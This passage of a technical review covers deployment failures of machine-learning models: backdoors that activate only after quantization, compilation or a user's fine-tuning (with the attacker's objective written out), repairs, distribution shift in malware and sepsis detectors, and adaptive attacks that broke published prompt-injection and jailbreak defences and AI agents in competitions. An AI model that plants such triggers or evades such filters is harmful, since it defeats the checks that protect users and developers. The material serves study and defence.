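For one image, γ was 2.55 and L about 564, so the weights had to move by at least 0.0032 to change the verdict. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by 0.0020, and the verdict first changed at 17%. This calculation covers one input at a time, and developers who don't know the trigger cannot calculate the margin for an image that contains it. Evans and Tanner estimated L instead of proving it, so the 0.0032 threshold is not a strict guarantee.

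### Compilation

A compiler can change a model's output without changing any stored weight. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers rearrange and combine operations to save time. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they can change the predicted class when two classes have almost equal scores or when later layers amplify the difference.

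*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack that uses such differences. The researchers built models that behaved like clean ones before compilation. After compilation, inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's result every time, and behaviour on clean inputs did not change. They tested six models with three compilers and two kinds of hardware. They also searched 100 real-world models and found natural triggers in 31 of them. An attacker could look for and use such triggers, but this count does not show how often ordinary inputs would set one off.

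### Fine-tuning with and without an attacker

Users of a published model often fine-tune it for their own purpose. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a model to misbehave after this step, even if the user's data are harmless. The attacker repeatedly simulates the user's fine-tuning, measures how far the resulting model is from the harmful behaviour, and adjusts the original weights θ to reduce that distance. In simplified form, the attacker minimises

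a · L_normal(θ) + b · L_harmful(ft(θ)) + c · L_harmful(θ + noise),

where ft(θ) is the model after simulated fine-tuning, and a, b and c are the weights of the three aims. The first term keeps the published model's behaviour normal. The noise term makes the attack less dependent on the particular fine-tuning that the attacker simulated.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that two Llama-3.2 models answered, with and without the attack.

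| Data used for fine-tuning | 3 billion parameters, original | 3 billion, attacked | 1 billion parameters, original | 1 billion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| Programming | 42.7 | 89.9 | 32.6 | 82.8 |
| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 | 19.8 | 93.0 |
| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 | 8.8 | 73.6 |

The attack's success varied widely with the user's choices in Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements, although they call it robust to those choices. They varied the settings for a version that made the smaller model advertise a company. After fine-tuning on medical questions, the company's name appeared in 43.6% of answers. The figure was 8.8% with LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights and needs less computing power. Making the learning rate five times smaller gave 4.8%, and doubling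 it gave 0.6%. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of users may be satisfied with these odds, but a given user's fine-tuning will often fail to activate the behaviour. The researchers had too little computing power to test models with more than 3 billion parameters.

The columns for the original models show the effect of fine-tuning without an attacker. Training on programming examples raised the larger model's rate of harmful answers from 4.4% to 42.7%, and training on general instructions raised it to 11.0%. The smaller model also became less safe after training on programming or mathematics, but its rate of harmful answers fell after training on general instructions or medical questions. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore weaken safety training, but the effect depends on the data and the model.

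Safety training may be easier to weaken than Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which survived three stages of clean training. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning examples reward the model for answering requests, which works against its training to refuse some of them.

Pruning can make a model answer more harmful requests even when no attacker has manipulated it. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 7.7% of harmful requests before pruning. It answered 9.3% after Wanda removed a fifth of its weights, 22.0% after Wanda removed half, and 29.0% after Wanda removed two in every group of four. These increases are much smaller than those in the manipulated models, but they can affect anyone who prunes a model.

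### Testing the final form

The most direct remedy is to repeat the tests on the exact model that users will receive, after compression, compilation and fine-tuning, with its system prompt and tools in place. Dardini and colleagues say that this would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments. That is true of tests that check whether the model swaps friends and enemies, but a general quality score might show only a modest drop. In the low-rank and compiler attacks, the input must also contain a trigger, so developers who test the final model could still miss the behaviour, as they could with an ordinary backdoor.

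Comparing the full-precision and compressed models on the same inputs helps developers find changes that an average would hide. Suppose a detector misclassifies 200 of 10,000 files at full precision. If compression corrects 75 of these errors and adds 75 new ones, the compressed detector also misclassifies 200, but the two versions disagree on 150 files, which developers can examine first. Dardini and colleagues recommend such comparisons. They also suggest compressing a model with several methods to look for inconsistent behaviour, but this can miss some attacks, because in their own experiments some survived a change of method.

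Developers who don't yet know the model's final form can still look for warning signs. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that users quantize a downloaded model or add noise to its weights, since either may activate behaviour that would otherwise appear only after fine-tuning. They also advise testing early in fine-tuning, because the harmful behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps.

Backdoor detectors may work less well on a model's final form. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted an ordinary backdoor in two small image classifiers and ran five detection methods on each. The methods detected the backdoor in two of ten cases at full precision and in none at 8 bits, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

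This result is narrow because four of the methods failed even at full precision, so the comparison depends on one method, Neural Cleanse, and two models. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest alteration that would move any image into a given class. If one class needs an unusually small alteration, the method treats it as the backdoor's target. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, the target class needed an alteration of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, the size was exactly 27.9 for every class.

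Pandey and Ye say this happened because rounding distorted the loss. But the identical values for ten classes could also mean that the 8-bit software gave the search no useful slopes. In their 4-bit test, they rounded the weights but did the calculations at full precision, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier. It failed on CIFAR-10, where 4-bit rounding had reduced ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%. If the software was the cause, developers could search a full-precision copy of the rounded weights instead.

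Pandey and Ye recommend running detection methods before quantization. This suits ordinary backdoors, which are already active at full precision, but it would miss the ones Dardini and colleagues built. Developers who want to find both kinds have to test before and after compression.

### Moving weights away from the attacker's rounding

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a repair for developers who have the full-precision model and will compress it themselves. They use task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two models' weights as a direction that adds or removes a behaviour. The repair computes the change caused by rounding, moves the weights the opposite way, and rounds again:

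δ = Q(W) − W,
W′ = W − αδ,
deployed model = Q(W′).

In the toy detector, w = 0.34 rounds to 0.3, so δ = −0.04. With α = 0.5, the repair raises the weight to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. Now s = 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, and the detector catches the files again. A weight of 0.31 would move to 0.315 and still round to 0.3. The repair changes the rounded values only of weights near the edges of their intervals, where an attacker may have pushed them. But in a model that no one has tampered with, if the weights are spread evenly over their intervals, a third of them would also cross an edge at α = 0.5, which can reduce accuracy.

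On an 8-bit image classifier for CIFAR-10, the repair lowered one attack's success rate from 97.5% to 0.5% and reduced the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point. The repair was less reliable at 4 bits. For one model and dataset, the researchers found no value of α that met their stricter accuracy requirement.

They also tested two language models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. In an 8-bit Gemma-2B that inserted a company's name into its answers, the repair reduced the frequency of these insertions from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same as at full precision. The repair worked equally well with NF4, but the MMLU score fell from 38.9% to 31.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Against another attack, which made the model refuse harmless requests, the repair reduced refusals from 60.7% to 10.3% in one 4-bit format. Adding random noise to the weights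 reduced them to 3.7%.

These results may also overstate what a developer could achieve without knowing the attack. From the values of α that keep accuracy high enough, the published procedure picks the one with the lowest attack success rate. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants cannot measure that rate and would have to choose by accuracy alone. Yang and colleagues exclude ordinary backdoors and cases in which an attacker has altered the quantization software. The repair produces another model, so developers who use it have to rerun their tests on the repaired and compressed version.

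## How do development data differ from the data met in use?

Developers who retest a model in its final form still test it on examples from the development distribution P. The deployment gap depends on how P differs from the deployment distribution Q.

Each example has an input x and a label y, and there are two ways to write the probability of drawing it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

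Here P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input within one class. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of change, each of which alters one factor and keeps the other fixed:

- In covariate shift, Q(x) ≠ P(x) but Q(y|x) = P(y|x). Developers might collect files from office computers and then sell their malware detector to people who play games. The detector meets many more games, but a program that was harmless in the office is still harmless.
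- In prior probability shift, also called label shift, Q(y) ≠ P(y) but Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Half of the test files might be malicious, compared with one in 1,000 in use, although the malware itself has not changed.
- In concept shift, Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x) but Q(x) = P(x). The company might decide that programs which display unwanted advertisements now count as malicious, so the same files get different labels.

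Real changes usually combine these kinds of shift. A malware detector receives only a summary of each program, such as the functions it calls, and a function that mostly malware called in 2016 may be common in harmless apps five years later. P(y|x) then changes even though every program keeps its label. Security researchers often call any change over time "concept drift", whichever factor it affects.

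A detector that classifies every possible input correctly stays correct under covariate shift and prior probability shift, but concept shift can make it wrong. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme two-class case, Q(y|x) = 1 − P(y|x), in which every correct verdict becomes an error although the inputs look the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label.

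### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Let π be the share of items that are attacks, r the share of attacks caught (the recall), and v the share of harmless items flagged (the false-positive rate). The detector's precision, the share of flagged items that really are attacks, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)v).

On a balanced test set, π is 0.5 and the precision is 99%. If only one item in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 items include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless items. The detector catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 999 harmless items, so its precision is 99/1,098, or about 9%. To restore 99% precision, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about one in 100,000.

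The detector is 99% accurate in both settings. If the loss is 1 for every wrong verdict, R_P(f) and R_Q(f) are both 1% and the deployment gap is zero, even though ten out of eleven alarms in use are false. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in use. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the loss reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Many studies report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also depends on the share of attacks in the data. A program that flags every file has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of files that are malicious, so its F1 is 0.18 if 10% of the files are malicious and 0.95 if 90% are.

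*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed how much an unrealistic share of malware in the test data can inflate a detector's score. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, but the best published result for a detector called MaMaDroid came from data with 86% malware. The researchers trained MaMaDroid on apps from 2014, 90% of them malware, and tested it on apps from the next two years. Its F1 was 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware. When they removed harmless apps until malware made up 90% of the test set, the same model's F1 rose to 0.96. DREBIN, another well-known detector, scored 0.94 on that test, slightly less than a program that flags every app as malware would score.

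### Using the future to predict the past

Pendlebury's team also measured how ignoring time affects test results. They took 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and split them in several ways. For the random split, they divided the apps into ten parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The table gives F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and test sets.

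| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row describes something a company could do. With a random split, the model is trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. A random split also puts members of the same malware family in both the training and test sets, and training on one variant may be enough for a model to recognise many others. If the harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, a model can tell them apart by the version of Android's programming interface they use, without learning anything about malware.

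How the data were split also affected which detector looked best. A developer relying on published scores would have chosen MaMaDroid, which scored up to 0.99. On random splits of the same data, DREBIN and a neural network would have looked about equally good. With the apps in time order, the neural network did best over the two years, averaging 0.64 against DREBIN's 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months.

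Even the scores in the last row may be too high. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one, two or three scanners, which made up about 13% of the collection they drew from. A detector in use has to judge these apps too, and they are probably harder to classify. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues, three of whom also worked on TESSERACT, later warned against removing examples with uncertain labels from a test set.

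Newer data show the same decline. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 had an accuracy of 92.5% on apps from 2017 and 61.5% on apps from 2021. The paper reports that the accuracy of its own proposed method, which uses AI agents without training them on the apps, stayed between about 87% and 92%. The comparison may not be fair, because any pretrained model behind the agents has probably learned from material newer than the apps, whereas the older detectors had not.

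Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found that detectors that combine several kinds of feature performed better over long gaps in time than detectors that use one, but their performance also declined. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested models that assign malware to families. One model named the right family for 11.5% of later samples when the data were split at 2020, and 29.9% when they were split at 2022. The later split also gave the model more training data, so the difference is not purely an effect of time.

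Larger collections make such tests easier to run but not necessarily realistic. *LAMDA* (2025) contains more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. About 37% are malware, so a developer who wants a realistic estimate of precision has to correct the class ratio first.

### Clues that exist only in the dataset

Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years and looked for ten common errors. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, meaning training with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. The researchers picked the papers as representative examples, so these percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. On average, 63%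 of respondents agreed with the findings, and all accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the errors.

Sampling bias can reveal the label, as one of Arp's experiments shows. Researchers often take harmless Android apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese ones. Arp's team combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google's store. DREBIN's recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, though its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that most strongly suggested an app was harmless was the web address of Google's store, so the model had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

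Text shared between training and test files can have a similar effect. Arp's team tested two methods that identify who wrote a program, using 1,632 files by 204 contestants in a programming competition. Many contestants pasted a personal template into every solution, whether or not the solution used it. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%. After they retrained the methods without that code, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The methods could recognise programming style, but they had relied on the templates because these made contestants easier to identify.

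Simple baselines can expose such clues. Kitsune uses an ensemble of neural networks to detect network attacks, and its developers tested it on recorded traffic from a simulated infection. In the recording, all harmless activity seems to stop when the attack starts. Arp's team wrote a rule that only counts packets in 10-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. The rule would probably fail against a quieter attack, so its success shows mainly that the recording was too easy a test.

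### The same errors with language models

Language models make it harder to keep training and test data apart, because companies rarely disclose their training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers they could find on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine errors, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the errors the reviewers found.

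The reviewers counted 47 papers (65%) as affected by data leakage, such as test data in the training set, though another passage gives 57%. They found direct evidence of full or partial leakage in 20 papers (28%) and judged it only likely in the other 27, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended.

A short calculation shows what leakage can do to a score. If a model has an accuracy of a on new questions and has memorised a share d of the test set, its measured accuracy is

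a + d(1 − a).

A model that is right 60% of the time would score 68% if it had memorised a fifth of the test. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of leak by training a model to find security flaws in code and adding part of the test set to its training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. The model trained on the data ten times, which helps it memorise examples, so a benchmark question that occurs once in a huge web collection may have a smaller effect.

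They then looked for signs that seven existing models had seen PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 notes that programmers had written about their changes, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately. The researchers call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely, but a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. They also searched for the code in the web collections listed in the GPT-3 paper and found no matches, but newer models may have been trained on other sources.

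Evertz and colleagues recommend testing on data published after a model's training ended. If a test set spans that date, developers can compare scores on the older and newer parts. A drop on the newer part suggests leakage (they write that it suggests the absence of leakage, apparently by mistake). But newer examples may be harder or different, so this comparison cannot separate leakage from ordinary change over time.

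Cutting inputs short is another error that persists from earlier research. One detector that Arp's team examined cut each piece of code to 50 tokens, which sometimes removed the information needed to tell whether the code was safe. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities, and eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. About half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than 512 tokens, so the label may describe a flaw in code that the model never received.

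The data used to develop filters for malicious prompts have the same problem as the app-store data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) assembles 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its main test uses 17 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A filter can label any prompt from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising its source. The study therefore leaves out one whole dataset at a time during training and tests on it, so that recognising the source doesn't help. Because 47% of the prompts are malicious, precision would still be higher in the study than in a service where attacks are rare.

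### A sepsis warning in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

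An outside study in 2021 measured an AUROC of 0.63 for a sepsis prediction model. The model caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, this was worse than earlier reports had claimed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so the result depended heavily on the hospital and the method.

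In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list possible reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outsiders. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order can improve the model's test score without giving anyone an earlier warning. Another is that Epic compared the model's predictions with labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

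Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong's team tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and this time the outside results were similar to Epic's or better. The table shows each system's performance at the score threshold that catches 60% of its sepsis cases. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the model raises no alarm.

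| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alarms was correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differ so much that a hospital using another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alarms than it expected.

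The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites, so the second is clearly better. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new design, because all four systems had tuned the second version on their own patients before the test. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases there.

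Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give an almost pure example of concept shift. They trained the second version of the model on patients from their own hospitals in Massachusetts, ran it on 198,494 later visits without showing doctors the scores, and compared those scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 with the one common in research, which they had used to train the model, and 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reports. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A hospital that switched definitions would therefore see its results change even if its patients and model stayed the same.

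### Which changes defeat which remedies

Testing on later data is the most direct way to measure change over time. Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for malware tests: all training files must be older than all test files, harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. The third rule is necessary because ordering files by time does not make the share of malware realistic. MaMaDroid's score of 0.96, for example, came from a test in perfect time order.

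Time-ordered tests also do not help against a sudden change after the last test date, because they measure only how fast performance fell in the past. Regular retraining may not solve this. The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may perform inconsistently over time.

Data from new sites can reveal differences between places that a time-ordered test at one site would miss. But a few sites are a small sample. A fifth health system cannot work out its own threshold from those of four others, and Wong's team advises every hospital to run a local test. Data from new sites also cannot reveal a later change that affects every site at once, such as a new official definition of sepsis.

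Reweighting needs no new labels. Under covariate shift, developers can multiply the loss on each test example by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which gives

R_Q(f) = E[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Suppose games make up 10% of the test files but 50% of the files in use, and the detector misclassifies 6% of games and 1% of other files. The test loss is 1.5%. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for games and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for other files, and the reweighted loss is 3.5%, the loss customers would experience. The formula fails if the test set contains no games, because no weight can make up for missing examples. New malware families cause the same problem. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies the formula to people who change their behaviour in response to a model. The weights then depend on the model, so developers need new weights when they update it.

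When class frequencies change, the weights are Q(y)/P(y). If the test set is balanced but only one item in 1,000 is an attack in use, each attack gets a weight of 0.002 and each harmless item a weight of 1.998. Reweighting lowers the precision in the earlier example from 99% to 9% and requires no new data. The reweighted figure is correct only if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same in use, and new kinds of malware would lower the recall.

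Neither form of reweighting works under concept shift, because both rely on labels from P that are no longer correct. Developers then need new labels from use, and these can take a long time to become reliable. Pendlebury's team cites evidence that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to stabilize, which is one reason why a study published in 2018 included no apps from after 2016.

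## Why do defences that pass development tests fail against attackers?

Testing on later data and reweighting old data both help when the files a detector sees in use change for reasons unrelated to the detector. But attackers look for files that the detector gets wrong, so developers have to estimate something other than its average loss to predict how it will do against them.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

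An ordinary test estimates the average loss under P, R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. To describe the worst case, let A(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker can make from x and still use. For a malicious program, these are the altered versions that still run and do the same damage. For a photograph, researchers often include every picture whose colour values differ from the original by at most a small amount. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, writes the limit as g(δ) ≤ ε, where δ is the change, g measures it and ε is the most the attacker may use. The worst-case loss is

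R_worst(f) = E[max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Suppose a malicious file has 10,000 usable versions and the detector misses ten of them. A version picked at random gets past the detector 0.1% of the time, but the worst-case loss on this file is 1 because the attacker needs only one version that works. An attacker who tried versions at random would need about 900 attempts on average, and an attacker who learned from each verdict might need far fewer.

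Nobody can check every member of A(x), so developers often use a list of k known attacks instead. If aᵢ(x) is the input x after the i-th attack, they measure

R_known(f) = (1/k) · Σ E[ℓ(f(aᵢ(x)), y)].

If the known attacks all lie within A(x), this average cannot exceed R_worst(f), but it can be any amount lower. It also does not predict how well the defence will withstand the next attack, because the attacker will design that attack after studying the defence. If the developers also trained the model on the known attacks, a good score may show only that the model has learned to recognise them.

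Security researchers test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the particular defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Many of the defences had only stopped the usual attack programs from finding a useful gradient to follow, without making the model more robust.

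### Twelve defences for language models

People can attack a language model in plain words, without knowing its mathematics. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developers' rules. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into a text the model will read, such as an e-mail or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

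Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate classifier as a filter. The other two depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run.

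| Defence | Approach | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Every case tested |
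| MELON | Secret knowledge | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The earlier figures came largely from fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks. When Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's own attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate was as low as 1%. In their adaptive attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, scored the defended system's response and used the score to improve the next text. The researchers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand because an attack can also fool the models that usually score such tests.

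The old and new rates measure slightly different things. A fixed test counts how many prepared texts work, whereas an adaptive test counts how many targets an attacker can breach through repeated attempts. In one of the methods, the attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, or 160 attempts in total. With that many attempts, an attack with an independent 2% chance of success each time would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Attempts in a real search are not independent, and the researchers used a different method against MetaSecAlign, so this calculation does not explain its result. But some of the increase in the table may come from repeated attempts alone.

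The attackers also had generous access. For example, the search program used against the filters received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Nasr and colleagues say they allowed this because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they leave the question of what resources that would take to later work. They warn against comparing the defences by these rates, since the benchmarks differ.

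People did better than the programs. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, covering a range of defences, models and tasks, and together they beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of challenges, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%. This comparison favours the people, because a challenge counted as beaten if any of the hundreds of participants solved it. Still, developers who had tested only with the program would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses in that set.

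### Public competitions against AI agents

A larger competition tested models as agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Several companies whose models were tested sponsored the competition and had staff among the researchers.

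Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as sorting e-mail, and let the participant control one piece of text that the agent would read. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most, a language model also judged whether the agent's final answer hid the attack from the user. This second condition matters because users tend to read an agent's answer and not the long record of what it did. It also makes it harder for an attack to succeed than in a test that counts every harmful action, so the competition's success rates are not directly comparable with those for the twelve defences.

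For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Assuming a constant rate, one success takes about 200 attempts against the most robust model and 12 against the least robust. These figures are averages over easy and hard scenarios and over novices and experts, so an expert who picks an easy scenario would need fewer attempts. For some combinations of model and scenario, nobody found a successful attack.

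Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. "Upper bound" is still too strong, because a more skilled group might have succeeded more often and the competition did not allow attacks spread over several turns. As the researchers say, the success rates do not measure how often anyone attacks real agents.

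The success rate also depends heavily on what counts as one trial. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier challenge in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. On a subset of the challenge, however, a single query made models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and with ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. A company could therefore truthfully say that its agent resists most attempts, even though an attacker who made ten good ones would nearly always succeed.

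### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Development tests can also assume an attacker who is too strong. In much image research, a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model, computes the gradient (the slope of the model's loss) and uses it to change each pixel by an invisible amount. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against elaborate ones.

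Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then examined web pages from a commercial phishing detector, which looks for sites that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In slides for a 2023 conference, they report that the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority did not resemble anything in the training set. The rest included the altered pages that NIST's taxonomy cites as real attacks.

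This evidence has a gap, because the sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain. A well-optimised attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the sample. The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A much larger study of phishing also found that simple methods often work. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven detectors on real phishing pages, six of them on a collection of 451,514. These detectors compare a page's logo or appearance with those of known brands. All seven did worse than their developers had reported. One of them, Phishpedia, caught 88% of pages that imitated brands it knew, but 70% when the test included other brands. Attackers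 often got past the detectors by removing a logo, changing its colour or writing "facebook" in capitals.

Part of the drop came from an outdated logo list rather than from attackers. Adding more recent versions of known logos to Phishpedia's list raised its detection rate on familiar brands from 74% to 88%. A detector can also catch most phishing pages and still be useless. With the original list, PhishZoo caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 94% of the legitimate ones.

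In network security, attackers rarely have access to the detector's parameters or even its verdicts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against network intrusion detectors. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical. But a gradient is only a quick way to find a good change, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could instead make random changes and keep the best ones. Tests with gradients may therefore still be useful as a substitute for a patient attacker who works by trial and error.

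### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17% said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five replies (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning itself. Three described evasion, though in two of those, both involving self-driving vehicles, the respondents doubted that it was deliberate. The other two described poisoning. In one, workers who feared that automation would replace them had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

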